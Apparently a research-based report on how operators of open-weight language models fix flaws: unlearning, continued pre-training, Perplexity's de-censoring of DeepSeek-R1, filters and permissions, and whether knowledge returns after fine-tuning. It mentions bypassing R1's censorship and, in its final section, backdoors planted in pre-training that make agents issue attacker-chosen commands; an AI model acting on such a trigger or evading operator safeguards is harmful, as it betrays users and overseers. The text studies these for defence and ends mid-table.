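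In another experiment, the team compared unlearning with retraining. They took a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on facts about fictitious authors and tried to remove the facts about a tenth of them. They then used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one trained without those facts. K-FADE scored 0.85, where 1 means no detectable difference, while the strongest recent method in the comparison scored 0.02. But K-FADE damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers about the remaining authors overlapped with the correct ones by 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. Because the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, the experiment provides little evidence about how closely unlearning can imitate retraining when the knowledge comes from pre-training.

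Removing a fact from a model doesn't teach it to answer "I don't know". When asked about a geology author born in Karachi, the original model correctly named Hina Ameen. After K-FADE removed a twentieth of the authors, including her, the model answered "Adeel Ahmed". The retrained model also made up a name.

The correction also fails to survive full fine-tuning. After 200 further training steps, nearly all of the biological knowledge had returned. McKinney and colleagues suggest saving the correction and applying it again:

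corrected model = fine-tuned model + (unlearned model − original model)

The subtraction isolates the change that unlearning made to each weight, and the addition applies that change to the newer version. This lowered the scores on biological weapons questions again, even when the newer version had been fine-tuned on the forget set itself, but it recovered only part of the original effect. K-FADE's correction carried over better than those of the older methods.

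The team proposes this for companies that control the weights and let customers fine-tune through a service. An operator running its own copy is in a similar position. If it fine-tunes its model every month on new customer records, it can add the saved correction each time and test the result with almost no extra work. If it switches to a model with different weights, it needs to calculate a new correction. The method doesn't formally guarantee that anything is gone, so it can't settle a complaint from someone who wants proof that a model no longer holds their personal information.

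Unlearning can target tendencies as well as subjects. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove toxic language by using pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. They attached a small network that tries to tell from the model's internal numbers which kind of text the model is processing. They then trained the model to make the two kinds indistinguishable:

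minimise α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_dom

L_retain measures how far the model's behaviour on harmless text has moved from the original. L_dom is the small network's error, which training tries to raise, and α sets the balance between the two.

On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score on the toxic examples fell to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for the next-best method. Sepahvand and colleagues also report that their correction held up better than earlier ones under further fine-tuning. The largest model they tested had only two billion parameters. If the method works on larger models, operators could correct a kind of flaw that developers have struggled to filter out of training data.

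### Continued pre-training

Unlearning adds no knowledge, and editing adds it one fact at a time. To fill a larger gap, an operator can continue pre-training the model on new text, using the same next-token prediction as before. The text might contain hundreds of millions of tokens for a specialist subject, or billions for a language.

The operator first cleans the text and removes duplicates. Training on new text alone makes a model forget older material, so the operator mixes in general text:

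L = (1 − λ) · L_new + λ · L_general

L_new and L_general are the prediction errors on the new and general text, and λ is the share of general text. A higher λ preserves more of the model's old knowledge but leaves less of the training for the new subject. Since the developer's data is usually unavailable, the operator has to use public web text instead and hope that it covers the same material.

Even then, a model trained repeatedly on a company's manuals may be unable to answer questions about them. An operator can make this less likely by having another model rewrite each document so that the same facts appear in several wordings. This works better for documented facts than for a language with few surviving texts.

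Further training can also shift a model's political slant. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on text scripted by the Chinese state. The model originally described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 of these scripted examples it described China as democratic. This shows that pre-training doesn't set such attitudes permanently, but the researchers were adding a slant. An operator who wants to remove one has to decide what a balanced account would look like and find enough text that provides it.

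Continued pre-training can also erode what the developer taught the model in post-training, such as following instructions. Operators therefore often start from the base model and restore the assistant behaviour afterwards, either with their own post-training or with a sum like the one McKinney and colleagues use:

new assistant = new base model + (developer's assistant − developer's base model)

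This can save the operator from repeating the post-training, but it requires the developer's base model, which rules it out for Qwen 3 32B.

### New tokenizers and converted architectures

Replacing a tokenizer is possible if the operator also replaces the rows of numbers that belong to it. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a common Swahili word into four fragments. The operator builds a new tokenizer from Swahili text, which gives the word a single token, and then needs a row for that token. A simple starting point is the average of the four old rows:

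new row = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

Tokens that appear in both tokenizers keep their old rows. The operator trains the new rows while the rest of the network stays fixed, then briefly trains the whole network on a mixture of Swahili and general text.

After this, Swahili text takes fewer tokens, so the model processes it faster and can fit more of it into its context. The model's Swahili does not improve much unless the final training is long enough to teach it more of the language. The averaged rows are only guesses, so the model performs worse than before until training corrects them. Any low-rank additions the operator trained for the old version may stop working properly.

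Some changes to the architecture need surprisingly little training. In 2023 researchers at Meta extended the context length of the company's LLaMA models from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. The models could not interpret position numbers above 2,048, so the researchers compressed the larger numbers into the familiar range:

new position = old position × 2,048 / 32,768

The token at position 20,000 therefore gets position 1,250. Neighbouring tokens now sit closer together than in the models' original training, but the models adapted within 1,000 steps of further training.

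Replacing the attention mechanism takes more work. One approach trains each new attention layer to reproduce the output of the old one, by minimising

‖old layer(x) − new layer(x)‖²

The operator then trains the whole network briefly so that the remaining errors don't build up from layer to layer. In 2024 a Stanford-led team used about 40 million tokens of text to convert an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to a form of attention that needs less computation. The converted model still scored clearly lower than the original on a test of general knowledge.

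A smaller structural change can cost much more if the operator wants nearly the original quality. Google researchers merged some of the parallel parts of a model's attention to reduce the memory it needs, then continued training with 5% of the original pre-training compute. For a model like the larger DeepSeek V4, 5% of the training text would be about 1.65 trillion tokens. Operators can lengthen a model's context on a modest budget, but usually only a large company can do a full conversion without losing much quality.

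### Perplexity's attempt to remove censorship from DeepSeek-R1

An operator may also want to remove behaviour that the developer put there on purpose. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoids political subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of the prompts and refused to answer the rest. The censorship also occurred in copies that people ran on their own computers, so it came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

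DeepSeek would probably not have corrected this itself. In February 2025, about a month after R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published its own version, called R1 1776. The Decoder reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a system to detect censored answers, which it used to collect 40,000 user prompts in several languages. The company also gathered factual answers and trained R1 further on the resulting data, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software.

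eWeek gives an example. When Perplexity asked the original R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the model restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the new model as unbiased and accurate, and says it kept its reasoning ability. The company tested for censorship with over 1,000 examples of its own.

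Independent tests were less favourable. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers when they gave R1 1776 their 10,030 prompts, but two AI judges rated only 41.83% and 37.5% of its answers factually accurate. AI judges make mistakes, and R1 may have lacked information about some of the obscure events in the prompts even before Perplexity's training, so that training did not necessarily cause the errors. Still, a user who assumes an uncensored answer is correct would often be misled.

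China Media Project (2025) found that R1 1776's English answers on most contentious topics had become more nuanced, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. Its Chinese answer about Taiwan still included the claim that the island has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Perplexity had included prompts in several languages, so either the correction had carried over poorly between languages or it had used too little Chinese material.

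Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, could also undo the correction without any further training. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening words of a model's reply and let it continue, which can reveal subjects that it normally avoids. This did not draw out refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, but it did from a quantised copy. Many operators run quantised copies because they fit on cheaper hardware, so they may get the old behaviour back without knowing it.

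Perplexity's task was easier than removing most pre-training flaws. R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored a prompt, which suggests that DeepSeek trained in the censorship after pre-training. Naseh and colleagues also bypassed the censorship on 97.86% of their prompts without changing the weights. The model could already answer most of the questions, so Perplexity mainly had to stop it from avoiding them.

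The Chinese answers may have a different cause. Fortune reports that evaluators compared Claude Sonnet's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Anthropic is an American company with no obvious reason to train its model that way, so the Chinese text in its pre-training data is a more likely source. If the same is true of R1, some of the bias China Media Project found came from pre-training, and a dataset built around 300 censored topics would have been too narrow to remove it.

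## The view that a flawed model can be managed from outside

A bank that uses DeepSeek-R1 to summarise loan applications has little reason to correct the model's answers about Taiwan. A small program can block political questions before they reach the model, without any change to the weights. People who hold this view would handle most flaws the same way. They think the risk depends on the whole system around a model, including what users ask it, what happens to its answers and what it can do without approval. An operator controls all of these, even though it had no say in pre-training.

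Leaving the weights alone also keeps earlier test results useful while engineers improve the prompts and the software around the model. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a company may have tested a model on hundreds of its own cases.

### The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," the companies write, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They think the risk also depends on the model's purpose and the safeguards around it. They list 30 types of risk under five headings: bias,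 harmful content, cybersecurity, data protection and the way people interact with AI.

Open-weight models often come as files alone, without the filters and monitoring that providers of closed models often include, so operators have to supply whatever controls they need. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, likewise says the business that deploys a system is responsible for securing it.

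Microsoft and Nvidia advise operators to start by checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the model file is the one the developer published. The check can reveal tampering after publication, but not flaws introduced in pre-training.

For problems that remain, the companies recommend layering input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, request rate limits, and human oversight. They reason that retraining a model and distributing new weights may take too long when a new threat appears, whereas an operator can update a filter quickly without waiting for the developer. But the companies are mainly concerned with security threats, and Help Net Security reports no figures on how well the controls work. Both companies also profit when more businesses run open-weight models.

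On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the tools combine tests with targeted post-training. Post-training changes the model's weights, so the tools don't rely on outside controls alone.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

An operator can use an input filter to check prompts before the model receives them and an output filter to check answers before the user sees them. The simplest filters search for a fixed pattern, such as a credit card number. For faults without a fixed pattern, the operator can use a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that scores each text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be faulty. The program then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches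 more faults but also blocks more good text.

Input filters suit subjects that the model handles badly, such as Chinese politics in R1's case. They can also rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, as GlitchPatch does with glitch tokens. Output filters suit faults that are visible in the text, such as an insult or a patient's address. However, a classifier used as a filter is also a trained model and has its own flaws. If its training text was mostly English, for example, it may miss insults in Swahili.

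An operator can also intervene while the model is writing. At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, z(i), and the program turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the program blocks the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. A company whose customers read only English could block every token containing Chinese characters, which would stop a multilingual model from switching to Chinese mid-answer.

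Names are harder to block because they often take several tokens, and most of those tokens also occur in other words. The program has to wait until all but the last token have appeared and then block the last one. Blocking a wrong name also doesn't ensure that the model writes the right one. A model that can't write "Nur-Sultan" as Kazakhstan's capital may write "Astana", which is correct, but it may also write "Almaty", which stopped being the capital in 1997.

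vLLM-Hook, an add-on from IBM for the vLLM software, intervenes inside the network. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the example of a bank whose assistant names a rival's similar product in 1% of its answers. The bank would give the tool examples of the error, and the tool would look for the connections that seem to cause it and steer the model away from it as it runs. The bank is hypothetical, and IBM gives no measured results. The tool needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it works only on open-weight models. Operators can therefore benefit from having the weights even if they never change them.

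### Supplying facts and checking answers

A document store can supply facts that a model lacks or has learned wrongly. Suppose a hospital's model has learned an outdated drug dose. The hospital can correct its answers in three steps:

1. A program splits the hospital's current guidelines into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, d, that represents its meaning.
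2. When a doctor asks a question, the program turns it into a list of numbers, q, in the same way and looks for the passages with the highest similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).
3. It adds the best few passages to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them.

When the recommended dose changes again, the hospital replaces one document. This suppresses the flaw rather than repairing it, because the old dose is still in the weights. It fails if the search returns the wrong passage or if the model answers from its training instead of the passage. Some developers supply tools for this, such as the retrieval pipeline Nvidia (2026) offers alongside its Nemotron models.

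Ordinary software can check some answers exactly, even if nobody knows why the model makes mistakes. If a model extracts data from invoices, a program can reject any answer that lacks a date, a supplier or an amount, and add up the items to check the total. If a user asks how many letters a word has, a program can count them.

Operators can also check generated code with programs that compile it, run tests on it and scan it for known security weaknesses. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything important. These checks should cover all the code a model writes, because its quality can vary for reasons the operator wouldn't expect. Zentera, which sells security software, cites tests by CrowdStrike in which ordinary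 details of the context affected DeepSeek-R1's output. Passing the tests doesn't prove that code is safe, though, because they find only the problems someone thought to test for.

### Limiting what the model can do

Other controls reduce the harm a fault can cause, even if no one notices the fault. If an assistant needs to look up customer records, the operator can give it an account that can read them but not change or delete them. The operator can also block internet access and set a maximum payment. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues for open-weight models partly on the grounds that safety depends on an AI system's permissions, logs and other controls as well as its weights. Such limits offer some protection even against a backdoor that ordinary tests miss, because a model can't reveal a password it can't access.

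The operator can also require a person to approve an answer or action before it takes effect. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, recommends human review partly because operators who host a model themselves may have no provider to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate outputs. Review works best when the reviewer knows the subject and has time to check. For example, a Swahili editor can correct clumsy Swahili that a manager who doesn't read the language would miss. Reviewers also become less attentive when almost everything they see is fine.

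Finally, operators can use the model only for tasks they have tested it on. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) notes that made-up statements may matter a great deal when a model summarises search results but hardly at all when it suggests ideas for a story. A model that often gets facts wrong may therefore be suitable for suggesting story ideas but not for summarising search results.

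The rarer a fault has to be, the more testing an operator needs. If a model answers n randomly chosen test cases without a fault, the operator can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. After 300 faultless answers, the rate could still be as high as 1%. The operator would need about 3,000 faultless answers to lower that limit to 0.1%. The test cases also have to resemble the questions real users ask.

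### How many faults a filter catches

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are faulty. A filter catches 95% of the faulty outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones. It stops 950 faulty outputs and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 outputs it blocks are faulty.

The filter judges 99% of good outputs correctly, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes outnumber the faults it catches by more than ten to one. The general formula is

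faulty share of blocked outputs = pc / (pc + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of outputs that are faulty, c is the share of faults the filter catches, and b is the share of good outputs it wrongly blocks. The same filter gives very different results when faults are more common:

| Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Faults missed | Good outputs blocked | Faulty share of blocked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
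| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 10% of them faulty, and a filter catches 95% of the faulty ones. Most of what the filter blocks is faulty, but users still receive 5,000 faulty outputs. A model with a 0.1% fault rate and no filter would give them 1,000. A filter therefore can't make up for a very unreliable model.

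When faults are rare, the main drawback of filtering is that users never get the good outputs the filter blocks. The operator can reduce this loss by having people check only the blocked outputs and release the good ones, although users would have to wait for them. At one minute each, checking the 10,940 blocked outputs would take about 182 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 hours for all one million.

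A stricter threshold might catch 99% of faults but block 5% of good outputs. In the first example, that would leave 10 faults and block 49,950 good outputs. If two filters with the original error rates made mistakes independently, using both would leave two or three faults and block about 19,900 good outputs. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a fault that is hard for one classifier to detect is often hard for another, especially if both were trained on the same examples.

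An operator also has to estimate the error rates. Wrongly blocked outputs are easy to find by checking a sample of what the filter blocked. Missed faults are much harder to find. In the first example, only about one in 20,000 of the outputs that pass the filter is faulty, so a sample of several hundred would probably contain none. Published tests can help operators compare filters or models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the Microsoft and Nvidia risk categories into a safety index that tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so refusing too much counts against a model or filter. But an operator's own users may ask quite different questions from those in the tests.

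### Filters from the developer

A developer can help operators without retraining the model by publishing a filter for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that developers sometimes release content filters with their models. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a multilingual content filter and a detector for personal information, as the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *NVIDIA、オープン世界基盤モデルやマルチモーダルRAGなどを発表* (2026).

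These are general tools. A filter for a particular flaw found after release would be closer to a software update. The developers of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, have said they will provide one for requests to delete personal data. They commit in the model's use policy, quoted in a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, to regularly publishing a file that reflects these requests and that operators can apply as an output filter.

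The file would contain hashes of the names of people who had asked for deletion. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the code. An operator's program could hash each name in an answer and remove any whose code is in the file. The file would not list the names openly, although anyone who guessed a name could check whether it was there.

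Such a filter catches only exact matches, so people can easily get around it by accident. "Anna Keller" and "A. Keller" have unrelated codes, so the file would need an entry for each version. An entry for "Anna Keller" would also remove the name of everyone else called Anna Keller.

Swiss AI has not yet supplied the output filter for its September 2025 model, according to *Apertus 70B 2509*, the model's description on Hugging Face. The developers still ask users to check the page regularly and strongly advise them to download and apply the filter every six months. They don't explain the delay, but they may not have received a request that calls for a filter.

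Even a finished filter might not reach everyone with a copy of the model. According to the forum thread, someone who receives an unmodified copy from a redistributor under the model's Apache licence doesn't have to accept the use policy, and so may never learn about the filter. The organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming events, list a newer version, Apertus 1.5. People can download it from Hugging Face only after logging in and accepting conditions, which gives the developers a chance to tell them about a filter.

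### Where outside controls fall short

A filter can only block a fault that it can detect in a single output. A slant on a border dispute may not be visible in any one answer. An operator who compared several hundred answers might notice the slant but still couldn't tell which of them to block. False claims are also hard to filter, because the filter needs the correct fact to detect them. An operator who has that fact can usually make better use of it by adding it to the document store.

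A filter also can't give a model an ability it lacks. If a model writes poor Swahili, a strict filter will leave Swahili speakers without an answer. Retrying helps if the fault is occasional. When one attempt in ten fails at random, two in a row fail only once in a hundred. Retrying won't help much if the model never learned the language properly. The operator could send Swahili questions to another model, but that means replacing the flawed model for part of its work. A document store can supply missing facts, but it can't realistically teach the model a language.

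Outside controls also protect users only if the operator installs them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards companies place around closed models are "effectively meaningless" for open-weight ones, because people can bypass them. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that anyone can easily disable external safeguards, but considers them useful against accidental harm and for companies that build products on a model.

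Whether a filter stays in place depends on the operator. Someone who wants to misuse a model will remove it, while a hospital has good reason to keep it running. For everyday flaws, the bigger problem is operators who never install a filter or don't know they need one. The provider of a closed model can add a filter once for all its customers, but each operator of an open-weight model has to install, test and update its own.

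## Whether further training removes a flaw or only hides it

An operator who doesn't want to rely on filters has to change the weights, and then needs to know whether the change will last. Suppose a law firm's model keeps citing a tenancy law that parliament repealed years ago. The firm fine-tunes the model on the current law, and the answers improve. The firm can then run three tests to check the result.

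For the ordinary-use test, the firm's lawyers ask about tenancies as they normally would. For the harmless-training test, the firm fine-tunes the model on something else, such as its letter templates, and asks again. For the restoration test, someone tries to get the model to use the repealed law again, for example by training it on a few old court rulings.

Most studies of unlearning use the restoration test because the researchers are concerned about attackers. The law firm controls its own copy of the model and doesn't face that threat. It needs the model to answer correctly in ordinary use and to keep doing so after the next round of fine-tuning.

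Even the ordinary-use test needs some care. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what models knew about biological threats, starting with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model that had lost the knowledge could still have looked well informed. The team dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

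The result of an unlearning test also depends partly on whether the test uses the same format as the unlearning data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found this by comparing a model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned from full documents. If the firm trained its model on question-and-answer pairs, it should also check what the model writes when it drafts a letter.

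### Knowledge that returns after harmless training

O'Brien and colleagues ran all three tests on the same models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For one, they first removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They trained another on all the documents and then applied circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal numbers for dangerous text but keeps them steady for harmless text.

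In ordinary use, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

The team then fine-tuned both models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuning did not increase the filtered model's knowledge of biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although nobody had trained the model on that subject. This is the paper's most important result for operators, because companies often fine-tune models on their own documents and have no reason to expect that doing so will undo a correction on another subject.

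*BLUR* (2025) reports a similar effect. Models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical research articles recovered some of it after fine-tuning on general-purpose text. All the harmless text restored some knowledge, and text that overlapped more with the unlearned material restored more. By that measure, the law firm runs a smaller risk with its letter templates than with a collection of property contracts.

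*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces the problem to syntax instead. If that is right, training on questions and answers about holiday allowances could revive old answers about tenancies because the sentences have the same structure. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes one defence, which is to paraphrase the forget set so that unlearning doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

### The wrapper account

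Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which they call a wrapper, on top of abilities that remain in place. The law firm's model would still contain the repealed law, plus a small adjustment that steers it towards the current one. Later training could disturb that adjustment without teaching the old law again, which would explain why the old answers can return after very few examples.

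*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) investigated why erased knowledge can return, using networks that learn logical clauses, where researchers can see which neurons carry which clause. They erased one clause and fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses, and the erased one came back. This could be because any random disturbance of the weights is enough to expose the clause again, or because the clauses share neurons, so that training on some of them also repairs the damage that the erasure did to others.

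The researchers measured how much of the weight change during later fine-tuning ran along the same line as the change during erasure. A value near 0 would mean that fine-tuning had moved the weights in a new direction, and a value near 1 that it had mostly reversed the erasure. The result was close to 1 in every scenario, which supports the explanation based on shared neurons. However, the evidence comes from a simple logical task, and nobody can read the contents of a large language model as clearly.

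*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the wrapper account. Unlearning lowers the probability of answers that contain the unwanted knowledge but may leave the structure behind those answers intact. Further training on related text can then strengthen that structure more than the replacement answers, even if the text contains none of the deleted examples. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, because its equations don't describe pre-training. Only experiments support the wrapper account for flaws that come from pre-training.

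### When a returning answer is new learning

Recovery doesn't always show that the knowledge was still there, because the harmless text may have taught the model something about the forgotten subject. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out that even a model that has never seen the forget set can learn this way. For instance, property contracts may mention enough of the old tenancy rules for a model to learn them.

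A fair test needs a second model, which someone has trained from the start without the unwanted material. The tester gives both models the same fine-tuning and compares them:

leftover knowledge = score of the unlearned model − score of the retrained model

Suppose that after fine-tuning on harmless text, the unlearned model answers 40% of the questions about the deleted subject and the retrained model answers 15%. The harmless text can account for 15 points, and the other 25 are evidence that unlearning left something behind. *When Forgotten Facts Return* uses this comparison and cites earlier work that used it on image models. In that work, fine-tuning on retained data alone restored the forgotten categories for most unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed as it was. At least for those models, unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

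*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how far new learning can mislead a tester. The researchers took a two-billion-parameter model that had never seen the test facts, which concerned 20 fictitious authors. They applied several unlearning methods to it anyway, then trained it on some of the facts. A score for how much of the correct answers the model could reproduce rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. A tester who saw only those scores might have concluded that unlearning had failed, when there had been nothing to unlearn. Li and colleagues used the experiment to make a different point, that suppressing a model's answers does little to stop it from learning the same material later.

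An operator usually can't make the comparison, because training the second model requires the developer's data. This hardly matters to the law firm, because if the model cites the repealed law again, the advice is wrong whether the model retained the law or relearned it. The firm can repeat its tenancy questions after every round of fine-tuning. It can also apply the correction after all other training or, as McKinney and colleagues suggest, reapply a saved correction.

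### Filtering and unlearning under deliberate attack

The restoration test matters to anyone who has to plan for hostile users. It is also relevant to the claim that only a new training run can repair a flaw from pre-training, because filtering the data requires a new run but unlearning doesn't.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific text about biological threats for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while the best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps. But the researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 could easily run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training text than to run more steps. None of their models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned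 the model and put the relevant passages in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related subjects such as biology. They compared three filters. The first removed whole medical documents, the second left medical words in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, and the third replaced those words with a placeholder. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activations for medical text towards a random pattern, to an unfiltered model.

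They then trained each model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as an untreated model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model with placeholders, 3 times fewer than the one that could read medical words but hadn't learned to predict them, and 1.5 times fewer than the one trained without medical documents. Before this training, the unlearned model had been much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, so that test alone would have made the least durable method look the most thorough.

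The 1.5-times advantage is small for a method that requires pre-training a model again. It may be small partly because removing whole documents misses medical sentences in articles on other subjects. How the developer filters can therefore matter more than whether it filters. Every filter's advantage over unlearning also grew with model size, which suggests that small experiments understate the advantage for the models most operators use.

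Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed medical knowledge while pre-training was still under way, found the same mismatch between the tests. Their largest models had about one billion parameters:

| Method | Rise in error on medical questions before the attack | Medical text needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Replacing medical words with placeholders | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
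| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing during pre-training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning raised the error most, but undoing it took about one-fourteenth as much text as undoing suppression during pre-training. Unlearning did better than document filtering here only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered, whereas Rathi and Radford applied it to a model trained on unfiltered data.

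Changes made during pre-training can also be superficial. In a smaller model, Glarou and Jaggi tried using one shared record of past weight updates for ordinary training and suppression, instead of two separate records. The error on medical papers, which suppression was meant to raise, rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But nearly all of that difference vanished within the first few steps of the attack, and undoing the suppression took almost the same amount of text in both versions.

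Every method in the table eventually failed. Even the most resistant model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pre-training text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens, but the two teams set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi trained a small model until it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger model questions that require specific facts, and a model can learn a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns those facts.

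A model can still give wrong answers about a subject that has been successfully removed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The team then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model with placeholders refused about twice as many as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. After a developer filters out a subject, both the developer and the operator may still have work to do in post-training.

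### Absence and resistance are different things

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slow recovery in experiments like these does not prove that knowledge is absent, nor does quick recovery prove that it is present.

One of their examples is a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its output. It starts at 0. It sees one unwanted example whose correct answer, Y, is either +1 or −1, and then n harmless examples whose correct answer is 0. With a step size of η, the weight ends up at

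θ = η(1 − η)ⁿ · Y

If η is 0.1 and n is 20, θ is about +0.012 or −0.012. The sign of the weight still shows exactly what Y was, so none of the information is lost, even though the output is so close to 0 that training seems to have erased the example.

Now someone trains the model on the unwanted example again, with the same step size, until the error (half the squared difference from Y) falls to 0.01. This takes 19 steps, compared with 18 if no harmless examples had followed the unwanted one. A model that never saw the example starts from exactly 0 and also takes 19 steps, so the two models are equally easy to train even though the first contains all the information and the second contains none.

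Real networks are far more complicated, so Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to further training. Switching the filtered model to another such set took little compute and let it learn the removed subject about as fast as the unfiltered one. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn the subject more slowly than the filtered one, although nothing had been removed from its training data.

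The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker takes this into account. Their evidence is limited to one pair of models and a short attack repeated three times, and it concerns only the restoration test. The law firm has no reason to make such a change, and the paper doesn't contradict the finding that filtered knowledge did not return after training on Wikipedia articles. But a developer that retrains its model, or an operator that uses unlearning, hasn't proved that the flaw is gone by showing that it is hard to restore.

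### Planted behaviour that survives training

Backdoors fit the tests awkwardly, because a model with a backdoor passes the ordinary-use test before anyone has tried to repair it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They used only clean data in those stages, training the models on examples of good answers, then on preferred answers, then with reinforcement learning. The finished models were agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the backdoor's cue appeared, it could still make them issue a command an attacker had chosen.

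The team tried two kinds of cue. These are the results for the largest model, which had four billion parameters:

| Point in training | Prompts where the backdoor worked, first kind of cue | Prompts where the backdoor worked, second kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| After examples of good answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
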